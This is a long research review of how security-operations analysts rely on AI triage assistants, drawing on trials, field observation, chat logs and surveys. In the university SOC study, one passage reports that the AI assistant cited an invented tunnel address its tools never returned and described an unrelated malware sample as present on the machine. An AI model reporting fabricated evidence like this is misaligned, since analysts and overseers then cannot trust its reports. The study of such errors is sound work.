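In the trial's headline result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. This figure is based on the assumptions that analysts review only the emails the agent calls malicious, that 12% of emails are malicious, and that the agent makes no mistakes. If the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall, and 20% of emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times. Bono calls this scenario pessimistic, although he says its precision and recall are close to Microsoft's own measurements.

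Either would be a large saving. About 83% of it comes from not reviewing the emails that the agent calls harmless, and only 17% from seeing its verdicts and explanations. The measure also leaves out the main risk. For analysts with the agent, attacks found per minute are

*πa* / *t*

where *π* is the agent's precision, *a* the share of correctly flagged attacks that the analyst confirms, and *t* the average number of minutes per flagged email. The agent's recall does not appear. An agent that missed half of all attacks would score as well as one that missed none, provided its "malicious" verdicts were equally reliable.

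Bono examines missed attacks separately and reports no significant loss of protection. With an agent that catches 80% of attacks, the combined system would catch 70%, against 79% for the control group. After adjustment for analysts' experience, the estimated loss was 4 points (*p* = 0.497). The trial was too small for a non-significant result to show that protection stayed the same, and the estimated loss exceeds the 3 points either way that Bono had given as an example of an acceptable change. At the trial's rates, analysts who reviewed the whole queue with the verdicts in view would catch about 81%.

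### How much weight the trial can bear

Bono made the planted errors from malicious emails that the agent had correctly identified, so those emails contained detectable signs of an attack. When an AI makes a real error and misses an attack, the email may be hard for people too, and unaided analysts might miss far more than 17%.

An experiment outside security shows how large this gap could be. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The model got about 31% of the questions wrong, and people had the right answer for fewer than a third of those real mistakes (8.9% of all questions). Bono's unaided analysts, by comparison, caught 83% of the planted mistakes. The people in this experiment were volunteers facing difficult questions, and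 analysts reading email should do better. Still, if reviewers could recognise only a third of the agent's real misses, the case for reviewing "benign" verdicts would be much weaker than the 1,000-verdict example suggests.

The pay scheme, by contrast, may have discouraged checks. Analysts earned between $35 and $85 for good-faith work, depending on their rank for speed multiplied by their rank for accuracy. A correct answer was worth four points on a malicious email and one point on a harmless email, for a maximum of 40. Accepting every verdict would have earned 35 points in almost no time. The error rates in the trial imply an average of about 33 points for the aware group and 29 for the control group. An analyst who wanted the top payment therefore had a good reason to accept the agent's verdicts without checking them, and the trial cannot separate that motive from automation bias. Many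 SOCs also reward speed, which makes the incentive fairly realistic.

Microsoft makes the agent and employs Bono, and his conclusion endorses the way the product already works. This conflict of interest matters most for the productivity claims. The 46% miss rate is easier to believe because it is an awkward result for a vendor to publish. In an earlier trial of its Security Copilot assistant, Microsoft reported that 149 novice analysts worked 25.9% faster and 7% more accurately. Ndichu and colleagues describe that trial as a vendor's evaluation of its own product that nobody else has replicated. An independent team could repeat the phishing trial fairly cheaply, preferably with the agent's real mistakes and several wrong verdicts per analyst.

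### Automation before language models

Concern about careless work with automated tools is older than the current AI assistants. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use*, Bridges, Rice and colleagues (2023) describe their study as the first hands-on user study of security orchestration, automation and response (SOAR) tools, which follow scripted playbooks to gather evidence, carry out routine steps and fill in tickets. The study was the final round of a US Navy competition with a $750,000 prize.

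The researchers, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, built a test network of about 50 virtual machines and installed six commercial tools in it. The 24 participants were 21 Navy analysts and three laboratory staff who also helped run the study. They followed written procedures to investigate intrusion alerts and suspicious files, with and without the tools. The researchers timed them, counted how often they switched windows, and graded each ticket for accuracy and completeness.

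Four of the six tools clearly shortened investigations, and none made them slower on average. Checking a suspicious file took about 15 minutes by hand but became almost instantaneous when a tool automated the whole sequence. However, all six tools produced worse tickets on average than analysts working by hand. Bridges and colleagues present the comparison mainly as heatmaps of scores rescaled to a 0–1 range, so it is hard to tell how much an employer would notice the difference.

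Overreliance is only a possible explanation. The tools filled in some ticket fields for one investigation and left them blank for the next, and vendors had only 13 working days to prepare and configure their products. Poor setup therefore caused part of the loss. But analysts could have noticed and filled in the empty fields, and the researchers suspect that they trusted the automatic entries too much. More experienced analysts did not produce more complete tickets.

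Analysts also tended to prefer the tools they performed worse with. The correlation was slight, and it relies partly on statistical estimates because 31% of the cells in the results table were empty. The tool analysts liked most did poorly on ticket quality and was mediocre on speed, while the fastest tool got middling ratings. A SOC that chooses an AI assistant by asking analysts which one they like could easily choose the wrong one.

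Before the tests, analysts named automation as the feature they most wanted. Afterwards, several worried that there was too much of it, and one wrote, "We need to review tickets before closing it out." A separate test, in which the researchers cut the internet connection, gave some support to this worry. One tool finished its playbook and warned that some queries had failed, but another finished and returned an incorrect result. An analyst who saw only that result might have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

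### Other experiments with wrong advice

Most trials of AI in security measure whether people do better overall, so they provide little evidence of what people do when the AI is wrong. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tested an investigation tool from Dropzone AI on 148 people in SOC and incident-response jobs. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), people with the tool finished two investigations 45% and 61% faster. They were 97% accurate on one alert and 85% on the other, compared with 86% and 81% for people without the tool. The summary of the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports 22–29% higher accuracy, which does not match those percentages and may refer to another measure.

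Virtualization Review also reports that both groups were equally confident in their findings, and takes this as a sign that the gains did not come from overreliance. Equal confidence doesn't show this, because someone who accepts a wrong verdict can be as confident as someone who has checked a right one. Testing for overreliance would have required cases in which the tool was known to be wrong, and the published accounts describe none.

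Researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, counted such cases in *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025). They gave non-experts a chat assistant for two tasks. In one, 34 people judged emails, and in the other, 24 people with a computing background judged records of network traffic. Everyone judged half of the items alone and half with the assistant.

| What the person did | Email task | Network task |
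|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 14 | 14 |
| Abandoned a right answer after wrong advice | 3 | 5 |
| Kept a wrong answer despite right advice | 8 | 6 |

Participants ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, but they also had many more chances to do so, because the assistant was right much more often than it was wrong. In the network task, about 13% of its answers were wrong, or roughly six out of 48. If the five abandoned answers came from those six, people gave in to nearly every wrong answer they received. These counts are tiny, and none of the participants was a professional analyst.

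*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) describes an even smaller study, which compared 11 master's students working unaided with ten who could use any language model. The models helped with easy questions, most of all with a legitimate email that nearly everyone in the unaided group took for phishing. On a hard question about matching defences to threats, several students with a model chose the wrong defence. The study was exploratory and deserves little weight, but its results suggest that models that help with routine cases may not help with difficult ones.

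Xu and colleagues measured the effects of right and wrong advice separately, with more participants. On questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people its two most likely answers with short explanations. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. The suggestions therefore did not significantly reduce accuracy on those questions, but they did little to help people catch the AI's mistakes.

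### Confident wording and early mistakes

In the email task, Tariq and colleagues found that the odds of people following the assistant's advice were almost five times as high when it gave a definite classification as when it hedged (β = 1.57, *p* = 0.026). This effect is helpful only if the AI is right more often when it sounds certain.

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes a similar effect in a simulated SOC. Participants worked through a series of alerts with an AI that was sometimes misleading. They accepted assertive recommendations more readily than cautious ones, and some mentioned the system's tone when they explained why. A run of confident recommendations also led people to accept the AI's output more quickly.

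The researchers report that participants soon settled into fixed patterns of trust. Some checked less and less as the session went on and came to describe their decisions as "obvious". Others saw a misleading recommendation early, kept checking by hand, and often overruled the AI even after it had improved. If this holds in real SOCs, the first week with a new tool could matter more than its average accuracy, and a bad start could leave a team checking unnecessarily for years.

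Fixed patterns of trust are a hypothesis worth testing, but the evidence for them so far is very thin. Malamas and Koutras give no sample size, effect sizes or statistical tests, and some of their participants were not SOC analysts. They also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order with the same AI behaviour, yet they compare people who met an early error with people who did not. Perhaps some participants failed to notice the early error, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

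Data from Microsoft's trial could provide a first test of whether catching an early AI error makes analysts warier. Every analyst in the aware group saw the false "malicious" verdict within the first five emails, and 46% of them recognized it as wrong. If catching it made them warier, those 46% should have caught the later false "not malicious" verdict more often than the others. Skilled analysts would tend to catch both errors anyway, so the comparison would need the control group's results on the same emails as a baseline. Bono does not report this comparison.

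## Observation of analysts using AI at work

In the phishing trial, Bono knew which verdicts were wrong because he had planted them. Researchers in a working SOC have no such list, but they can watch how analysts handle real alerts over months, when the analysts' own names go on the closing reports. The most detailed study of this kind concerns the Companion, the university SOC's AI assistant.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

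Two doctoral students worked regular shifts as tier 1 analysts in the SOC as part of a fourteen-month study. They used participant observation, a method from anthropology in which researchers learn a job by doing it. The SOC had 10 to 20 student analysts at any time, two full-time analysts and two managers. The researchers built the Companion while working the alert queue, tried it on their own tickets, and offered it to colleagues for the last four months.

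Only experienced analysts got access, because they were less likely to miss incorrect information in a draft. Banstola and colleagues told them to treat the output as decision support, and nobody had to use it. The analysis covers 108 tickets from 29 April to 31 July 2026. Six analysts handled them, but three handled 100 of the tickets. The results therefore describe a few experienced volunteers using a tool that management had not officially approved, and the researchers expected this to make them more cautious than usual.

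For each ticket, two researchers compared the Companion's draft with the report the analyst filed. They coded most of the tickets independently and agreed on 99% of their coding decisions, so the account of what analysts changed is probably reliable. But they had also built the tool and had an interest in its success.

### What the analysts kept

The analysts reused the Companion's text, in whole or in part, in 91% of tickets. They kept its verdict in 67% and its recommendation in 69%. Measuring their trust by the amount of AI text in the final report would therefore overestimate how often they accepted the AI's judgement.

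Banstola and colleagues used a text-matching score that ignores word order to measure how much of each draft analysts reused. Even a report written from scratch scores about 50%, because it mentions the same addresses and machines as the draft. The median score was 96.7%, and analysts usually either used nearly all of a draft or wrote their own. The most common partial edit, made in 20 tickets, was to paste in the draft and change only its recommendation.

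When analysts changed a verdict, they nearly always made it less serious:

| Companion's verdict | Closed as benign | Closed as uncertain | Closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The analysts lowered 34 verdicts and raised two. They never overturned a "benign" verdict or added an action that the Companion had not recommended.

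Many of these changes were sensible. Of the 26 verdicts that changed from uncertain to benign, 15 were for the Cloudflare tunnel alerts, where the analysts relied on their knowledge of student habits. But the same reasoning could have led them to close a ticket for a tunnel that an attacker had opened from a student's laptop. Banstola and colleagues give no comparable reason for the other 11 changes.

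In all 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the Companion's statement that it was uncertain. A colleague who later reopened one would see it marked "benign" with no sign that the evidence had been inconclusive. The Companion's logs still recorded its uncertainty, but only the research team could read them.

In all seven outright conflicts, the Companion labeled the alert "malicious" and the analyst labeled it "benign". In one, the Companion was clearly wrong. A Windows machine had contacted a harmless public service that shows visitors their IP address. Some data-stealing malware uses such services, so the alert linked to a page about one malware sample as background. The Companion's draft described the sample as though it were on the machine, but also noted that no matching activity had been found there.

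The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much an outside address's clean reputation should count against a malicious signature. In four of those, the analysts closed the tickets as benign because the firewall had already dropped the traffic. In their study of a supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues counted failed attacks separately from benign triggers. Under that scheme, a blocked attack is still an attack, so some of these disagreements may have been about what "benign" means. Anyone who later tries to score the verdicts would have to settle that definition first.

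### The screenshots

The first version of the Companion reported its lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts were unwilling to rely on it, and one insisted on repeating the lookups by hand. From 28 May, the tool attached a screenshot of the web page behind each lookup. Analysts already used such screenshots in their own reports, and could see at a glance that the model had not made up the result.

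Use of the Companion rose from 1.4% of the SOC's tickets in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, peaking at 65.4% in the final week. After the change, 90% of the closing reports included at least some of the tool's screenshots.

The researchers worked alongside the analysts and saw their attitude change soon after the screenshots arrived. This is useful evidence, but the figures alone can't isolate the cause. Only three of the 108 tickets predate the screenshots. On 17 July, the researchers also added a new default prompt (the model's standing instructions), which changed the report layout in response to analysts' requests. The last four weeks began at about that time, so the comparison is between a period with neither improvement and a period with both. Weekly use also depended on who was on shift.

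Higher use doesn't show that analysts checked more. A screenshot makes checking easier, which should help if the effort account is right, but it can also reassure someone who barely looks at it. In the mistaken malware report, for example, the Companion looked up the sample on VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine and shown real malware, but that malware was unrelated to the machine under investigation. To catch the mistake, the analyst had to ask why the Companion had looked up that file.

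Customisation has a similar drawback. Analysts could write their own prompts, setting the order of lookups, the report layout and the conditions for abandoning a line of inquiry. Median reuse was 98.2% on the 55 tickets with an analyst's own prompt and 69.8% on the 38 with the original default. A draft that follows an analyst's usual routine is quick to read and check, but the AI may also stop investigating where the analyst would have, and then both will tend to miss the same attacks.

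### Were the analysts still critical?

Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern about over-trust, and they have some good evidence. The coders found one case in which the Companion cited evidence its tools had never returned (the invented tunnel address), and the analyst had caught it. In 12 tickets, analysts tracked down a device, user or other detail the Companion had not found. In 51, they added at least one screenshot of their own. Some of these screenshots probably filled gaps and didn't test a claim, but they suggest that the analyst did more than read the draft in nearly half the tickets.

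Other evidence is less reassuring. Analysts sent the Companion a message after their opening request in only 17 of the 108 tickets, and they asked for raw evidence in only six. In the last two weeks, one of the heaviest users told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." The analyst may have sensibly preferred a tool that removes tedious work, but may also have been getting out of practice at investigating alone.

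The direction of the changes fits both views. An AI without local knowledge will raise too many doubts, and good analysts will remove them. Busy analysts also have a reason to remove doubts, since a benign ticket needs no further work. Analysts' responses to wrong "benign" verdicts, the dangerous ones in the phishing trial, would help distinguish the two explanations. The study provides almost no evidence on this, because analysts accepted all 38 "benign" verdicts, which would happen if every verdict was right or if nobody checked them.

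The phishing trial gives a rough idea of how many errors this clean record could hide. Suppose *k* of the 38 verdicts were wrong, and these analysts missed each error with the trial's probability of 46%. The chance that they would overturn none is

0.46<sup>*k*</sup>

which is 46% for one wrong verdict, 21% for two and about 4% for four. Four or more would therefore be surprising, but one or two could easily have gone unnoticed. Nor were attacks especially rare among these tickets, since the analysts themselves closed 24 of the 108 as malicious.

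No independent analyst reinvestigated the tickets. Banstola and colleagues discuss whether the analyst or the Companion was right in the seven conflicts, but they do not assess accuracy in the 72 tickets where the two agreed. They acknowledge that the analysts had read the Companion's reasoning and so could not judge it independently.

The time records might have helped show how long analysts spent checking the Companion's work. The three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes per ticket, and the researchers estimate that the Companion saved them 30–50% of their time, based on the analysts' own recollection of how long manual work took. The recorded times also include periods when the Companion was investigating and when the analyst was doing something else. The time from the finished draft to the closed ticket would be more informative, because it is the most time the analyst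 could have spent checking. The Companion logged the timing of each run, but the published results give only the total.

An earlier test by the same group suggests that reviewing an unfamiliar case takes a substantial part of the time. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou report how long the two researchers took to work eight tickets both by hand and with the Companion. The four tickets they worked by hand first took 64 minutes, and then 28 with the Companion. The four they worked with the Companion first took 40 minutes, and then 42 by hand. People work faster the second time with either method, so the fairest comparison is between first attempts, which averaged 10 minutes per ticket with the Companion and 16 by hand. That saving is worthwhile, but the comparison is between different tickets, with only four for each method.

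### AI as a starting point in a company SOC

Another embedded study found similar caution in a commercial setting. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026), in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*, placed two doctoral students in a multinational company's SOC for six months. The students worked with 18 participants, ranging from analysts to the head of security, to build language-model tools that write database queries, find machines that have stopped reporting to the security system, and explain the cause of an incident. Two of the researchers also worked on the Companion study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

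Analysts did not accept the tools automatically. An early version of the query tool produced generic or invented values because it could not read the details of the alert, and analysts complained that it disrupted their work. They used it more once it could take in log data and draw on examples from their own investigations. Hahn and colleagues describe analysts treating the AI's output as provisional and considering whether they could inspect a result quickly, whether similar inputs produced similar answers, and whether checking a result took more effort than the AI saved.

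These are reasonable tests, but an AI that makes the same mistake every time would pass the second. One new recruit also described starting investigations with the AI's incident analysis, to find an approach and understand the cause of the alert. This may be a good way to learn the job, but the recruit then has no independent view to compare with the AI's, and has had little chance to learn what its mistakes look like. Hahn and colleagues focused on adoption and did not count the errors analysts caught or missed.

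### 3,090 questions to GPT-4

Chat logs provide much larger samples. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) analysed 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. In about 31% of the queries, analysts asked about computer commands, most often what a command found in an investigation would do. In another 22%, they asked for help with writing, such as making an incident description clearer. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

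Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts prefer evidence they can use to make their own decisions. That may be true, but this version of GPT-4 was poorly suited to giving verdicts. It had no access to the company's security systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. An analyst who could show it only a fragment of a case had little reason to ask whether the whole case was malicious. The Companion, by contrast, could look up the evidence itself and gave a verdict on every ticket without being asked.

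The 4% figure also understates how often analysts received the model's judgement. When they asked what a command did, the answers often pointed out suspicious behaviour, described the risks and recommended next steps. An explanation that calls a command a likely attempt to log in without a password is nearly a verdict, and an analyst can over-rely on it as easily as on a label.

The logs contain a few signs that analysts noticed mistakes. One analyst stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, while two others continued after apparent errors. Follow-up questions are harder to interpret. Most multi-step conversations had only two or three queries, and a second question about a command could be a check on the first answer or just the next thing the analyst wanted to know. Singh and colleagues did not systematically assess whether the answers were correct and had no data on how the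 investigations turned out, so they cannot say how often an analyst believed a wrong answer.

The users were also volunteers, and their use varied widely. One person sent about 600 queries, while 34 of the 45 were in the low-use group. CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* describes plans for a follow-up with two years of data that would compare the logs with analysts' own accounts. This should help explain why analysts asked what they did, but someone would still have to grade the AI's answers to measure overreliance.

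### Agreement and accuracy at Microsoft

Microsoft has records from far more organisations, but many of its accuracy figures depend on analysts' own decisions. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that recommends how to classify an incident. Its classification model achieved 87% precision and 41% recall on hundreds of thousands of incidents it had not seen before. These figures were measured against the classifications that customers' analysts had given those incidents, so if an analyst had dismissed a real attack, a model that also dismissed it would have been marked correct.

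Using analysts' decisions this way is understandable, since nobody could reinvestigate a million incidents. But the scores measure agreement with analysts, and agreement can rise without any gain in accuracy once analysts see the AI's answer first. Let *A* be the share of incidents on which the AI and an analyst working independently would agree, and let *d* be the share on which the analyst simply copies the AI. If analysts copy on a random selection of incidents, the measured agreement is

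*d* + (1 − *d*)*A*

If *A* is 80% and analysts copy the AI's answer half the time, the figure rises to 90%, even though the AI has not improved and the analysts may have become worse. The system also retrains every week on customers' past classifications, which could include mistakes analysts copied from the AI.

Microsoft's Dynamic Threat Detection Agent searches for attacks that other tools have missed and raises its own alerts. According to Security Point Break (2026), over 120 days, 80.1% of 1,088 graded alerts from 208 organisations were correct. In the same period, the agent ran more than 236,000 jobs and raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated. If each job covered one incident and produced at most one alert, that would be roughly 35,000 alerts, of which about 3% were graded. The graded alerts may not be typical, and none of these figures measures how many attacks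 the agent missed.

Two earlier Microsoft studies that Bono cites used data from live operations to compare organisations before and after they adopted Microsoft's AI assistant. Both used difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. This removes trends that affect both groups, but not the effects of other improvements that adopters made at the same time. One study measured how long incidents took to resolve, but not whether analysts resolved them correctly.

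The other included a measure closer to accuracy, the probability that a closed incident reopens. A drop in that probability could mean that analysts are making fewer mistakes or that they are noticing fewer, and the measure cannot distinguish between the two. As a hypothetical example, suppose analysts wrongly close 4% of incidents before they get an AI and later discover half of those errors, so 2% of incidents reopen. With the AI, they wrongly close 5% but discover only a fifth of the errors, so 1% reopen. The reopening rate has halved, although analysts are making a quarter more mistakes.

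### Attacks that nobody noticed

Tickets and chat logs are good evidence of how often analysts use an AI, what they edit and where they disagree with it, but poor evidence of missed attacks. Asking analysts how confident they are would not reveal those attacks either. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), analysts said they worry more about missed attacks as they delegate more to language models.

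To find missed attacks, someone has to reinvestigate closed tickets. Banstola and colleagues suggest hiring independent analysts to do this for some of the tickets in their study. If one "benign" closure in 100 were wrong, a team would have to recheck about 300 randomly chosen ones for a 95% chance of including at least one error. One of the university's analysts estimated that a usual ticket takes 15 minutes by hand, so this would take 75 hours. If one in 1,000 were wrong, it would take about 750 hours. The new investigators would have to work without seeing the AI's draft or the original verdict, and they could still miss an attack that left no trace in the logs.

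## Surveys, interviews and incident reports

Asking analysts about their work takes much less work than reinvestigating hundreds of closed tickets, and most say they can catch the AI's mistakes. In 2026 the security company Swimlane polled 500 security professionals and leaders in the US and UK, all at organisations that already used AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 92% were confident that they could identify an incorrect or incomplete AI recommendation. In Microsoft's phishing trial, however, analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict caught the attack only 54% of the time.

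### Confidence in catching mistakes

These two figures don't strictly conflict, because someone who catches half of the errors can truthfully say they can identify one. Wrongly accepted "benign" verdicts rarely come to light, so analysts who miss half of them may believe they catch nearly all. It would be more useful to ask respondents when they last overturned a "benign" verdict.

Swimlane also asked when people would trust their own judgement over the AI's. *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* (Zorz, 2026) reports two common answers: when the evidence in front of them conflicts with the AI's answer, and when acting on a recommendation could disrupt the business. A wrong "benign" verdict seldom creates either situation, because analysts see conflicting evidence only if they open it, and closing an alert doesn't disrupt the business. Overriding the AI in these two situations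 therefore mainly protects against wrong "malicious" verdicts, such as one that would disconnect a working server.

About one in five respondents named over-trust as their biggest concern about AI in the SOC, according to TechCentral.ie's *SOC staff generally pleased with AI's impact, but worries remain*. It was the most common answer, just ahead of exposing sensitive data. People may trust their own vigilance more than their colleagues', though some respondents were leaders worrying about their staff.

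Leaders were more enthusiastic about AI than practitioners. Of the leaders, 74% described their organisation's use of AI as extensive, compared with 49% of practitioners, but the two groups came from different organisations. In a separate poll of 500 people, which the vendor Rapid7 commissioned from the research firm Omdia, however, frontline teams were confident in AI and executives were more wary. Neither poll is enough to conclude that one group generally trusts AI too much.

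Swimlane sells an AI platform for SOCs, so it benefits if buyers hear that staff are happy and in control. The survey answers about over-trust and lost skills are less favorable to the company, which makes them somewhat easier to believe.

### Lost practice

In the same poll, 24% of respondents (about 120 people) said AI had limited their ability to build skills, while 62% (about 310) said it was helping them. Job satisfaction had risen for 91% of those who said AI had limited them and 92% of those who said it was helping, so a manager can't take a team's satisfaction as evidence that its members are still learning.

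According to Zorz, junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by handling the same kinds of phishing email and malware dozens of times, and AI now does much of that work. Losing this practice lowers the chance that a check reveals an error (*q* in the inequality from the section on theory). Checking then becomes less worthwhile, so analysts do less of it and lose still more practice.

Some of the 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* argued that only experts can reliably spot a language model's mistakes, while others thought the models helped junior staff most. If both are right, junior staff benefit most but can't reliably tell when the models are wrong. Several SANS instructors similarly worry about analysts accepting confident, well-formatted answers that they lack the skill to question, according to Help Net Security's *The SOC's visibility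 gap comes down to staffing* (2026).

In Swimlane's survey, 47% of respondents expected the profession to become harder to enter. Most of these expected employers to demand more of applicants, and the rest expected juniors to have fewer chances to gain experience. Another 41% expected new jobs in overseeing and validating AI, which would require the judgement that analysts used to build through routine casework.

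Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* reports less gloomy results from a poll of 534 security and IT leaders by the startup Strike48. In that poll, 42% said they were retraining tier 1 analysts to supervise AI agents, and 30% said they were hiring more entry-level analysts. Neither poll tested anyone's skills. A SOC could test its analysts by having them investigate a few cases without AI every six months and comparing the results.

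### What people admit in interviews

Interviews can reveal behaviour that a poll misses. The 25 practitioners interviewed came from 17 organisations and included analysts, engineers, managers and people who test defences by attacking them. They rated five risks of using language models in a SOC, and over-reliance received the highest rating in almost every interview. A few admitted they did not always verify the model's output.

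The real number may be higher, because people tend to exaggerate how carefully they check. The researchers tried to reduce this by promising anonymity and telling participants nobody would evaluate their security practices. On the other hand, they put over-reliance on the list themselves, with a definition that mentioned reduced human oversight, which may have made over-reliance seem more important.

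Participants attributed over-reliance mainly to human factors, including time pressure, fatigue, lack of expertise and habit. They also mentioned the model's ability to produce a coherent argument for a wrong answer, and said that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share a decision with an AI. Analysts who feel only part of the blame would have less incentive to check, even if the SOC traced every mistake.

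One SOC manager described how people might gradually stop checking a model's output. They find that the model works well in daily life, start using it for security, skip one review because that is easier, and keep skipping until the model makes decisions without anyone noticing. The account is plausible and fits the theory, but the researchers, who labelled each claim as either experience or expectation, classed it as expectation.

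*Human Factors in AI-Driven Cybersecurity*, the consultancy OwnYourAI's summary of a smaller interview study with 19 professionals, gives 47% (nine people) for automation bias and 63% (12 people) for scepticism towards AI alerts. With so few participants, these percentages may not reflect rates among analysts more widely.

Neither percentage is an error rate. The nine people with signs of automation bias might each have accepted one wrong verdict in their career or one a day. Calculating an error rate would require the number of wrong verdicts they saw and the number they accepted. Nine out of 19 is also a very imprecise estimate of how common the bias is among professionals. If the 19 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 24% to 71%.

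If both counts are right, at least two of the 19 people were in both groups, since nine and 12 add up to 21. The same person can trust an AI too much in some cases and doubt it in others, and labelling analysts as "trusting" or "sceptical" would miss this.

### How much authority to give an AI

*Navigating Autonomy* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2024) asked 27 security experts, mostly senior managers, how independently an AI should work on each of their own tasks. The experts chose among five levels, from an AI that only supports a human decision to one that acts with no human involvement. In between, a person might have to approve each action or might only be able to veto it.

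The experts found this hard, and their answers depended on the task, the benefits and risks, and their trust in the tool, which depended heavily on its transparency. They were willing to let AI monitor systems, analyse large amounts of data and raise alerts, but they wanted people to handle communication and to bring knowledge of the organisation into final decisions. The preference for using organisational knowledge fits the university's tunnel alerts, where the analysts knew about student habits and the Companion lacked that information.

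These interviews are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, only about a third of organisations used AI security tools or planned to, so many of the answers were probably predictions. In Strike48's late-2026 poll, 74% of respondents had deployed AI agents in their SOC. 30% of teams gave agents high or full autonomy, 23% let them act within set boundaries, and 47% had people carry out or approve each action.

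Strike48's president argues that the models are mature enough for more autonomy, so the company has a reason to present this caution as a problem. The 47% may also overstate how much control people have, because an agent has full autonomy in practice if its approver accepts every proposal without reading it.

Respondents most often chose proven accuracy in their own environment over time as a condition for trusting an agent's autonomy (57%). This is sensible, but a SOC can't prove that accuracy by comparing the agent's verdicts with those of analysts who have already seen the agent's verdicts.

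### Explanations and recent results

Showing analysts an AI's reasoning gives them more to read, which Singh and Mulgund (2025) call "explanation load" in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*. They interviewed analysts, detection engineers and security chiefs about working with AI tools that summarise and rank alerts. Attention had moved from the raw events to confidence scores, highlighted evidence and records of where the data came from, all of which someone had to read and verify. Rastogi (2025), in *Measuring the Security and Cognitive Impacts of Explainability in AI-Driven SOCs*, surveyed 248 people about what analysts want from explanations.

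Singh and Mulgund also found that trust moves in cycles of deference and scepticism. According to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, it tends to rise after visible successes and fall after errors or well-publicised failures. But missed attacks often stay hidden, so a team could grow more trusting during a quiet month in which the AI was missing attacks.

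Interviewees also considered whether they could defend a decision to regulators, lawyers or auditors. When they disagreed with the AI, their organisations used second opinions, dual approvals and written reasons for overriding it. These procedures make careless overrides less likely, but they begin only once somebody disagrees, so they don't protect against an analyst accepting a wrong verdict without question.

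Singh and Mulgund report 12 interviews, but the university reports 32, perhaps because the research continued after the paper. The paper is probably more reliable, because the university states that AI wrote its account and a staff member edited it. The findings come from what interviewees remembered about their trust, and nobody compared those memories with their decisions.

### Too little trust

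Many practitioners trust AI tools too little rather than too much. In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*, Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals, recruited mostly through LinkedIn and their own contacts, about machine-learning tools, excluding language models. Only 11 respondents (19%) reported high trust in AI recommendations. Another 34% reported partial trust, often because they could not see how the tool had reached its result. More than half of respondents had received no formal training in AI.

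Yet 84% said AI had succeeded in filtering out or reducing irrelevant alerts. One respondent trusted it "for correlation, not for action", and another was pleased that it removed 80% of "the junk". But filtering is also an action, because if the AI removes an alert before anyone reads it, the team is relying on it to be right. Survey respondents can therefore report low trust in AI even if their SOC relies on it for thousands of decisions a day.

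Analysts often have good reason to distrust AI alerts. A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* had a model that kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. A team that sees this every morning will stop reading such alerts, and may then miss a real theft that looks the same. Even so, most participants wanted models to err on the side of false alarms and leave the final decision to people. That is reasonable as long as people have time to investigate the extra alerts.

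Teams also ignore alerts for reasons unrelated to trust. In a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells AI for investigations, 55% of alerts received no investigation or validation, and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* quotes a Dropzone executive who blames the volume of alerts and slow manual work. If the executive is right, greater trust in an alert would help only by moving it up the queue. A quarter of respondents worried that incorrect AI investigations or actions would harm security. That is a good reason to test a tool, but it does not show that they had rejected one.

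### Incidents

None of these polls and interview studies documents an attack that succeeded because an analyst accepted a wrong AI verdict. Practitioners described such attacks only as possibilities. One security chief, for example, imagined telling a customer that ransomware had encrypted its systems because of a language model's mistake.

The closest thing to an incident is a comment in Boughton and Reid's survey that an AI tool "flagged a VIP for phishing" because of bad training data and "caused chaos". The respondent gave no date or organisation and did not say whether an analyst had reviewed the verdict. The error was also a false positive involving a VIP, which is hard to overlook.

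Ignored alerts are easier to document. In 2013, thieves stole about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. The company later acknowledged that its security team had seen some of the intruders' activity and decided it did not need immediate follow-up. The warning was correct and the company had a record of it, so the mistake became clear once the theft was discovered. That record alone doesn't show whether the team distrusted its tools or had too many alerts.

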